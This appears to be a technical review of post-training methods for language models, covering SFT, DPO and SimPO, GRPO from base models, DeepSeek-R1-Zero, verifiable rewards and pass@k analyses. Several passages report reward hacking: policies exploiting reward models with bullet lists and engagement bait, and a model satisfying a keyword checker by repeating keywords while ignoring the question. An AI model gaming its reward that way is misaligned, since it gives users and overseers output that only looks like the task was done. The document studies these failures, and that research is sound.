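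Meng and colleagues tuned each method's settings and found a less favourable result for ORPO. It did better from an SFT checkpoint than from a base model, so the separate SFT stage still helped. Even from the SFT checkpoint, ORPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 14.7% against 15.1% for Mistral and 12.2% against 18.2% for Llama 3. Developers can combine imitation and preference tuning in one stage, as ORPO does, but these results do not show a benefit from doing so.

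### Reinforcement learning directly from the base model

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, removed SFT more completely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using about 7,500 prompts from real conversations and a reward model fitted to preference data. They applied this training directly to the base models, to base models after SFT, and to released instruct models after the same SFT. For SFT, they used 6,000 prompts with responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

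Each run had two versions. In one, the model answered directly, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other, it wrote out its reasoning first, and only the answer received a reward. The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. Averages can be negative because scores on one benchmark, WildBench, range from −100 to 100.

| Starting point | Llama, direct answer | Llama, reasoning first | Qwen, direct answer | Qwen, reasoning first |
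|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −28.4 → 9.8 | −28.7 → 15.6 | −19.8 → 23.5 | −20.8 → 29.0 |
| Base + SFT | 7.1 → 32.1 | 11.5 → 35.4 | 12.0 → 31.0 | 18.8 → 34.7 |
| Released instruct + SFT | 18.5 → 35.8 | 19.4 → 44.0 | 17.1 → 31.8 | 21.1 → 39.2 |

The base models gained the most from reinforcement learning but had the lowest final scores. For Llama with direct answers, the gains were 38.2 points from the base model, 25.0 after SFT, and 17.3 from the instruct model after SFT. A model further along in training is the better starting point for a developer who wants the best final policy, even though reinforcement learning adds less to it.

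SFT raised the final direct-answer score by 22.3 points for Llama and 7.5 for Qwen. The Qwen base model was already better at chat, so it may have had less to learn from demonstrations. Starting from the instruct model added another 3.7 points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen with direct answers. With reasoning, it added 8.6 for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen.

Bhaskar and colleagues emphasise that their Llama model trained directly from the base beat Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat, 15.6 to 10.1, although the released model had a much more elaborate training process. But the released model had the higher average over all seven benchmarks, including creative writing and general knowledge, at 30.8 to 28.7. The result also depended on more data than the 7,500 prompts, because the reward model had learned from many human preferences. For Qwen, the model trained from the base beat the released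 one both on chat and overall.

On creative writing, base Llama scored 47.5 after reinforcement learning with direct answers, and 75.2 after SFT alone. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations didn't teach the model a writing style that it could learn from a few thousand examples.

These results are much better than those from applying DPO to a base model in maths. One likely reason is that GRPO compares the policy's own samples. If a group contains three useful answers and thirteen aimless continuations, the reward model can score the answers higher and so teach the policy to answer at all. Pairs of equally well-formatted solutions can't teach this. But chat is also a different task from maths, so we can't attribute the whole difference to online sampling.

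The reward model mattered about as much as SFT. When Bhaskar and colleagues used ArmoRM instead of their usual reward model, Llama after SFT scored only 8.8 with direct answers, down from 32.1 and slightly below the result from the base model without SFT. Changing the source of the demonstrations from Gemini to GPT-4.1-mini made little difference; the final score was 33.2.

The comparison with instruct models is harder to interpret. The extra SFT lowered the score of Qwen's instruct model from 23.1 to 17.1 before reinforcement learning, perhaps by undoing some of its earlier tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't report a run that applied the same reinforcement learning directly to the released models, so we don't know how much the extra SFT affected the final scores.

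### Starting from a released model

Meng and colleagues compared SFT checkpoints and released instruct models in their tests of SimPO, a method that resembles DPO but has no reference model. SimPO defines the reward as $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and trains the model to make the preferred response's reward exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin.

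Neither of their two setups, "Base" and "Instruct", applies preference tuning directly to a base model. In the Base setup, they first fine-tuned a base model on 200,000 conversations. In the Instruct setup, they used released models from Mistral and Meta. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won before preference tuning, after DPO and after SimPO, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

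| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: start / DPO / SimPO | Arena-Hard: start / DPO / SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT checkpoint | 8.4 / 15.1 / 21.5 | 1.3 / 10.4 / 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, released instruct | 17.1 / 26.8 / 32.1 | 12.6 / 16.3 / 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT checkpoint | 6.2 / 18.2 / 22.0 | 3.3 / 15.9 / 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, released instruct | 26.0 / 40.3 / 44.7 | 22.3 / 32.6 / 33.8 |

The released models always finished higher than the SFT checkpoints, but which starting point gained more depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO added 9.7 points to the released Mistral model and 6.7 to the SFT checkpoint. On Arena-Hard, it added 3.7 points to the released model and 9.1 to the checkpoint. The same reversal occurred with DPO on Llama and with SimPO on both models. These figures therefore don't support a general claim that earlier tuning reduces or increases the gain from preference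 tuning.

The two setups also used different preference data. The SFT checkpoints trained on existing pairs from the UltraFeedback data set. For the released models, Meng and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had each model write five new responses, then used a ranking model to choose the best and worst. Those pairs matched the policy's behaviour more closely. Fresh samples from the policy also helped in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, so some of the released models' advantage may come from their data.

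Another problem is that Meng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the released models had been through SFT alone or the full RLHF process, so the new round of preference tuning may have been their second.

The best $\beta$ also seemed to depend on the starting point. With the weak Mistral SFT checkpoint, a smaller $\beta$ could improve results on AlpacaEval 2 even though the policy moved further from the reference. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference may not be worthwhile. A large $\beta$ worked better in some other setups, such as with the released Llama model.

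ArmoRM, the reward model that performed badly in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, significantly improved Meng and colleagues' results when it ranked the five responses. A reward model may be good enough to choose from a fixed set of ordinary responses but not to train a policy that is continually optimized for higher scores. If so, experiments that appear to compare starting points may partly reflect how well the reward model suits each kind of training.

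### Templates and judges

A base model can score badly because it doesn't answer in the format the test requires. Bhaskar and colleagues' base Llama scored 36.6% on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, when prompted for direct answers and 26.5% when prompted for reasoning. After reinforcement learning on 7,500 chat prompts, the scores were 55.2% and 56.2%. The model probably learned to give answers in a form that could be marked, since those prompts are unlikely to have taught it that many facts.

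An SFT checkpoint has usually learned the chat template before preference tuning starts, so its starting score already includes the benefit of knowing it. When a base model learns the template during tuning, the same benefit counts as a gain from reward training. Gains from different starting points are therefore hard to compare, although final scores are less affected.

Automatic judges can also distort the final scores. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 and people compare SFT summaries with PPO summaries. People chose the SFT summary 43% of the time, while GPT-4 chose it only 27% of the time with a simple prompt and 32% with a prompt that added conciseness as a criterion. GPT-4 with the simple prompt therefore gave PPO a much larger advantage over SFT than people did. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 with this prompt favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

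In Meng and colleagues' tests, a method called CPO sometimes beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, which had no correction for length, but CPO's responses were 50% longer on average. The released Mistral model, for example, scored 22.6% with CPO and 21.0% with SimPO on Arena-Hard, but 23.8% with CPO and 32.1% with SimPO on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.

Policies can also learn to exploit a reward model's preferences. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained to answer directly exploited surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned first used subtler methods such as engagement bait. Similarly, SFT on another chatbot's responses could help by teaching a style that automatic judges may already favor. But style probably doesn't explain all the gains. In Bhaskar and colleagues' human evaluation on WildBench, the Llama model that had SFT and then learned to reason before answering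 beat both its direct-answer counterpart and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

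## Training on checkable answers from base and instruction-tuned models

A policy trained against a reward model can raise its score with bullet lists or engagement bait. Neither raises the score when a program compares the final number with the known answer, so developers can train against such a program for much longer before the score stops being a useful measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model this way without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

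### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters. A fixed prompt described a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own tags. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, checked by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running code on test cases, and to having the tags in place. It did not score the reasoning itself. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human-written solutions would limit the methods the model tried.

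At each step, GRPO sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point, because its coefficient was only 0.001 and the team replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several sampled answers raised the share to 86.7%. The base model was already far from a random policy when training began. If it had a 15.6% chance of answering each training question correctly, 93% of groups of 16 answers would have contained both right and wrong ones. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied the same approach to a model with a trillion parameters.

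The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. When the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, response length and accuracy both jumped. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment".

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give two reasons for caution about that description. They ran DeepSeek-V3 Base on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection and found that it wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reward training. R1-Zero wrote such reflections more often, but its responses that included them weren't necessarily more accurate.

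Their other reason is that the usual form of GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Because tokens in long wrong answers are penalised less, the policy may drift towards such answers without reasoning any better. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the group's standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. The formula in Guo and colleagues' peer-reviewed paper doesn't divide by length, so it's unclear how much this bias contributed to the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses.

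### What R1's demonstrations changed

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The mixing is unsurprising, since the base model had learned both languages and the reward for a correct answer was the same whichever language the reasoning used. R1-Zero was also fairly weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had left out.

For R1, the team began with SFT on a few thousand worked solutions in a readable, conversational style. They then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. After that, they ran SFT on a mixture of reasoning and general data, and finally reinforcement learning with both checkers and reward models. The table shows scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and GPQA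 Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Checkpoint | Most recent training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL from the base model | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on worked solutions | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on mixed data | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
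| R1 | RL on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The worked solutions mostly taught the model how to respond. Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at competition maths. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then restored most of the lost maths performance and barely changed the IFEval score. The last stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 but less than two on AIME.

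Dev2 scored below R1-Zero on all three reasoning tests, and the finished R1 still trailed on two, but these results don't establish that SFT held R1 back in maths, because the runs differed in other ways. Dev2's training included the language reward and limited responses to 32,768 tokens, whereas R1-Zero improved sharply once its limit was twice that. The table does show that a base model can learn to solve competition problems without task demonstrations, and that the same rewards won't make it a good general assistant.

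### Precise instructions, from three bases and three tuned models

The DeepSeek team trained one base model in two ways. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* by applying the same kind of training to base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts.

Each task combined an ordinary request with constraints that a short program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear. The reward added up the constraints a response met. With equal weights, a recipe that met two of its three constraints would earn two-thirds of the full reward.

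Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the 25 types of constraint in IFEval and 29 new ones. They also built a second test, IFBench, from 58 other types. Leading models of the time scored above 80% on IFEval and often below 50% on IFBench, which suggests that developers had trained them on IFEval's types of constraint.

| Starting model | IFEval, before → after | IFBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
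| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Not measured → 88.2 | Not measured → 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO (built on Llama 3.1) | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.2 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | Not measured → 87.8 | Not measured → 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, base | Not measured → 70.4 | Not measured → 46.6 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |

On IFEval, the instruction-tuned model finished above its base in all three families, by 4.0, 1.3 and 4.1 points. On IFBench, the bases finished ahead by 9.5, 7.8 and 2.0 points. So earlier tuning seems to help with familiar constraints and hurt with unfamiliar ones.

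I doubt this is really an effect of the starting point, or at least not only that.<br>

The base models used a prompt that told them to reason before answering, and their responses could be up to 10,240 tokens long. The tuned models used their own chat templates, with a general limit of 2,048 tokens. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the better results on IFBench. In Bhaskar and colleagues' chat experiments, reasoning first also raised the final scores from every starting point. The comparison doesn't include an instruct model trained with the reasoning prompt, which would help to separate the two explanations.

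Other runs in the same paper suggest that the differences are not robust. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen's instruct model on a mixture of single requests and longer conversations, it scored 54.8 instead of 45.9 on IFBench's single requests, enough to erase the base model's lead. In that experiment, the Qwen base model trained on single requests scored 79.9 on IFEval, compared with 87.8 in the table. Since two runs from the same base model differed by about eight points, the 1.3-point gap between base and instruct is weak evidence of a real difference.

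A smaller experiment includes the SFT checkpoint that most such comparisons lack. GRPO raised IFEval from 72.8 to 85.8 when it started from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, and from 81.1 to 89.7 when it started from the checkpoint after DPO. Starting after DPO led to a higher final score but a smaller gain, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' results for chat. The final IFBench scores were 28.6 from the SFT checkpoint and 30.6 from the DPO checkpoint, so here DPO did not reduce performance on unfamiliar constraints.

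### Process models

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether SFT on the task helps later reward training. The task was to turn a written description of a business process into a diagram in BPMN, a standard notation for workflows. They started from two released instruct models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, so the models they call "untrained" had extensive instruction tuning but no SFT on process diagrams.

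The SFT data contained 1,552 examples. The reinforcement learning stage used an algorithm related to GRPO, with four attempts per description. A program scored each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities and averaged the scores. *Syntactic* quality measures whether the diagram obeys the rules of the notation, *pragmatic* quality measures whether it is simple enough to read, and *semantic* quality measures how closely it matches a reference diagram. An invalid output received −1.

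| Model and start, after RL | Valid outputs out of 105 | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no task SFT | 88 | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 |
| Llama, task SFT | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, no task SFT | 94 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 |
| Qwen, task SFT | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |

SFT raised Llama's final syntactic score by 0.262, equivalent to about four of the 16 rules. For Qwen, the difference was a statistically insignificant 0.017 among descriptions where both versions produced a valid diagram. Qwen's semantic score was 0.032 lower with SFT, a statistically significant difference.

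Rombach and colleagues think that Llama's first attempts without SFT were all so poor that ranking them taught it almost nothing, whereas Qwen could already write in the required format. They also think SFT tied Qwen to the patterns in 1,552 examples. This explanation fits the theory of coverage well. But the two models differ in size as well as family, and they trained each configuration only once.

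Each result comes from a single run, which matters a lot here. The researchers ran two versions of the code for the same reward formula. With the second version, Llama's syntactic score was 0.839 without SFT and 0.869 with it, a gap of 0.030 compared with 0.262 for the first version. Since the formula was identical, much of the larger gap is probably due to one unlucky run. SFT still led to more valid outputs with the second version, 101 against 39.

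Llama's syntactic score was higher with SFT than without it in four of the six reward designs (counting the duplicate), and Qwen's in only one. The contrast between the two models looks real, but its size is very uncertain. The significance tests don't settle this, because they account for variation between the 105 descriptions but not between training runs.

### Why model families differ

In mathematics, too, the same training gives very different results in different model families. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models with GRPO, using the same settings, on sets of about 8,000 problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks for seven of the models.

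| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9 | 61.9 |

Every model improved, but Llama finished well below where the similarly sized Qwen2.5 7B started. On GSM8K, however, Llama rose from 39.7% to 79.2%, whereas DPO from base models had produced only modest gains on that benchmark. Some of the improvement may come simply from learning to stop after answering, since base models often continue until they reach the length limit.

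The models also changed in different ways. Mistral Small went from almost never verifying its work or backtracking to doing so in about half of its responses. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B did these things from the start and changed little. Mistral 7B's responses grew longer too, but many were incoherent text in several languages. An experiment on one model family can therefore be misleading about what reward training does in general.

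#### Question-and-answer text in pretraining

One likely cause is chat-like text in the pretraining data. Zeng and colleagues point to the large amount of synthetic data in Qwen2.5's pretraining. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. They suspect that the developers joined each question to its answer and trained on the combined text, which would be nearly the same as SFT.

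The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. When Liu and colleagues gave several base models a bare question, with no instructions, the Qwen2.5 models answered it every time. DeepSeek-V3 Base was the most likely to continue the text in some other way. The Qwen models are therefore closer to SFT checkpoints than their name implies, and an experiment that starts from one can't tell us how reward training works without demonstrations. Liu and colleagues also found that extra pretraining on maths raised the level that Llama 3.2 3B could reach with reinforcement learning, which is more direct evidence than a comparison between families. (Running RL on checkpoints from partway through pretraining is another way to study this.)

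#### Prompt templates

A prompt can also hide abilities a model already has. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math models on five maths benchmarks before any reward training, changing only the prompt.

| Prompt | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, average |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
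| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

R1-Zero's template made the 7B model look as if it couldn't do maths at all. This can inflate the apparent benefit of training. Zeng and colleagues' trained version of that model scored 80.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem benchmark. In their own test, the untrained model had scored 63.6%, for a gain of about 17 points. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the untrained model with the question alone, 50.6% with the chat template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. Measured from those scores, the gain would be 11, 30 or 80 points. (Liu and colleagues allowed only 3,000 tokens per answer, so the comparison is rough.)

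The effect is the opposite for a model such as DeepSeek-V3 Base, which needs a template to answer questions. No single prompt is fair to every model family, and a base model's score before training partly reflects the prompt. Rewarding a fixed format, such as a box around the final answer, causes a related problem. Zeng and colleagues found that this discouraged exploration in models that were poor at following instructions. If a model solves a problem but omits the box, training discourages the correct solution.

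#### Leaked problems and meaningless rewards

Test problems may also have been in the pretraining data. The 2024 AIME problems were public before the release of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, so nobody can rule this out from the scores alone. Suppose a base model has partly memorized the answers to six of the 30 problems and gives each one 30% of the time. If reward training makes it give them every time, its score rises by 14 percentage points without any improvement in reasoning. This could happen without training on those six problems, as long as the model got some practice at recalling answers.

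Rewards unrelated to correctness, often called *spurious rewards*, help check where a gain comes from. When Clay and colleagues' random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math 7B's maths scores, the gain must have come from habits the model already had. These could include recalling leaked answers, formatting responses better and working through problems more soundly, but the scores don't show which of them contributed.

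By 2025, unusual training behaviour in Qwen models was familiar enough that Agashe and colleagues added a Llama model to their experiments partly to control for it. Adding a second model family seems like the minimum, since a result from Qwen alone could reflect Qwen's pretraining. A run with random rewards would also help to show how much of a gain depends on checking the answers. Neither precaution would detect test problems that had leaked into the training data of every family, which requires testing on problems written after the models were trained. IFBench takes a similar approach to instruction following, using new constraints and unreleased prompts.

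### Checkers and human preferences

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in long runs. They used preference rewards only in the final 400 steps of R1's 1,700-step last stage, since more steps could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero trained against its checkers for 10,400 steps. Allowing longer training is probably the clearest practical advantage of a checker over a model of human preferences.

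This method is limited because few requests have an answer a program can check. Guo and colleagues had to use human-annotated data and short runs of reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that even in instruction following, many constraints people actually set have no simple test, and some that do are rather contrived.

Policies can also game a checker by satisfying only what it measures. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required certain keywords, at least 972 words and several highlighted sections. The trained model ignored the shop and repeated the highlighted keywords over and over. Writing style could not make the checker count a missing keyword as present, but the checker did not test whether the response answered the question about the shop.

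Training on constraints cut the Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3, although its scores on maths and general knowledge fell only slightly. After the same kind of training, the Qwen base model scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute these low scores to the lack of earlier post-training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zeng and colleagues measured 88.2% on GSM8K for the base model before any such training. Either the training damaged the model's maths or the evaluation failed to extract its answers.

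Rombach and colleagues saw a subtler failure when they replaced the penalty for invalid diagrams with a reward of zero. After SFT and reinforcement learning, Qwen drew nearly the same simple diagram for every process. Each diagram broke about four of the 16 rules, but 104 of the 105 were valid, and they were very easy to read. Counting invalid outputs as zero, the average reward was about 0.75, up from 0.56 after SFT alone. The version trained with the penalty would have earned 0.76 by the same measure, with more varied diagrams, so the policy had settled on a safe way to score well rather than the best one. GRPO-style training has little to compare once all four attempts at a description look alike.

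Developers can combine rewards from a checker and a preference reward model. Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a bonus when a response met some constraints and also scored well with the preference model, and subtracting half a point when it met them but scored badly. AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6, close to its level before training. IFEval reached 86.1, compared with 92.2 with the checker alone. IFBench reached 30, compared with 44.6 with the checker alone and about 25 before training. The combined run was shorter and sampled half as many responses per prompt, which may account for part of the gap.

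## Whether reward training adds abilities the starting model lacks

Reward training on checkable answers can raise a model's score in two ways. The model may become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, which researchers call *sharpening*, or it may begin to solve problems it never solved before, which they call *expansion*. Researchers infer sharpening when pass@1 rises but pass@k at large $k$ stays flat or falls, while expansion appears as a rise in pass@k at large $k$. Many had expected expansion because self-play in games such as Go produces strategies that the starting policy had no realistic chance of playing. Experiments since 2025 have given seemingly contradictory results.

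### What pass@k can and cannot show

The pass@k curves from before and after training can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and after reward training it solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two never. The trained model solves more of the problems until about $k=80$, and the base model solves more after that. A crossing like this shows that training reduced the model's coverage, even though almost any user would prefer the trained model.

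Pass@k is weaker evidence of what a model can't do, since a model that solves a problem about 1% of the time can still fail 256 times in a row. A rise in pass@256 after training may also come from reweighting solutions the base model could already produce. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to 2%, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 99.4%, even though the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem in 100,000 attempts.

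Lucky guesses can inflate the score when $k$ is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that picked one at random would score 64% at $k=1{,}024$. Guessing tends to favour the base model, whose answers usually vary more.

Sampling settings can also hide solutions that a model is able to produce. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. At a temperature of 0.6, a common setting that favours likely tokens, the second token's probability drops to 2.5%. Many samplers also keep only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Here that removes the second token, so any solution that needs it will seem to be missing. Reward training usually concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so the same settings may hide more of a trained model's solutions than of a base model's.

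### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained maths models with their starting points on six maths benchmarks, with $k$ as high as 1,024. Most of the trained models came from Zeng and colleagues, who had applied GRPO directly to base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

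The trained models led at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k=128$. Two models from other groups, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but fell behind as $k$ grew. The pattern was the same on programming problems and on maths problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

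The base models received the same prompt as the trained models, with no worked examples. Liu and colleagues showed that an unsuitable prompt can badly lower a base model's score. Such a prompt would make the base models look worse, so it can't explain their lead at large $k$.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but the coding results also suggest that lucky guesses don't explain the correct answers, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

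On Minerva, training raised the success rate on many problems towards 100% and left fewer at 10% or 20%. It also increased the number of problems with a success rate of zero. On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

A further test is less convincing. Yue and colleagues measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's responses under the base model:

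$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A low value means that the base model finds the text easy to predict. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, and the researchers conclude that the base model could already produce this reasoning. They used only two problems, with 16 responses per model for each. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, which can hide a decisive step. A single one-in-a-million token in a 1,000-token solution raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, yet it makes the whole solution a million times rarer.

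Changing the algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained one base model with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and compared each trained model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256. On new problems from the same collection, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Over the course of one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of eight helped slightly. So did raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but the base model stayed ahead.

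By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every $k$. The base model's size therefore wasn't what limited its coverage. Demonstrations can teach a solution that the student would almost never sample on its own.

### Habits from pretraining

Yue and colleagues couldn't inspect the data used to train Qwen or Llama. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text and three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contained solutions written as code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contained solutions in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which part of the data a response resembled.

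PPO training on GSM8K problems then rewarded the models only for correct answers. Within one pass over the problems, a 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets was writing almost all its answers in the TinyGSM format. Its pass@1 rose most during this switch. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 answers rose by about 5%, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

Training didn't always favor the most common or the most accurate format. One model initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but training moved it to TinyGSM. The policy gradient can explain this shift. If OpenMathInstruct1 answers were right 10% of the time, TinyGSM answers 30%, and other answers never, the average reward would be 0.146. The OpenMathInstruct1 format would then score below average and lose probability, while TinyGSM would gain it.

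But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model moved to that format instead, although its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. It finished with a lower score than the other model. Initial accuracy can't explain why the model moved to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Perhaps it was improving faster in the format it had been trained on more.

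Model size also changed the outcome. The billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same mixture, came to answer mostly in ordinary language and reached a higher final accuracy.

In these experiments, reward training selects among habits from pretraining, but it may also do more. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM improved even though it had no other format to switch from. Training on GSM8K also improved results on harder benchmarks that the models hadn't trained on.

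Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable with about the same pass@1. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. A KL penalty therefore does not dependably preserve coverage.

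### Gains that an average can hide

In *ProRL* (2025), named after their method for prolonged reinforcement learning, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that long enough training extends the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the base model, but in their runs, further steps lowered pass@256. If prolonged training works, its success therefore probably depends on more than the number of steps.

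Reward training can also make some problems newly solvable even when the pass@k curve stays flat or falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested, throughout training, the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 didn't show the gain.

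Chance alone would make some problems switch from unsolved to solved and others switch back. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 72% chance of solving it at least once in another 256 attempts. Sampling the untrained model again would show how much of the switching is noise. Noise can't easily explain another result in the same paper, where pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when the researchers limited updates to one subset of the training problems.

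The choice of training problems seems to matter. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that pass@128 improved only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. This could reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with some of the contrary ones, since base models have seen so much ordinary maths and code that there is little left to gain at large $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that, in released models, choosing problems near the limit of a model's ability often raised pass@k at both small and large $k$, while ordinary RLVR was less stable at $k=256$.

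### Combining skills

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that combine two simpler skills. They wrote biographies of thousands of invented people, using 39 relations such as "spouse" and "business partner". A model had to learn some facts during training and read others in the prompt. For example, a question might ask for the job of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt might name the new editor, while the model has to remember who the editor's business partner is and what that person does.

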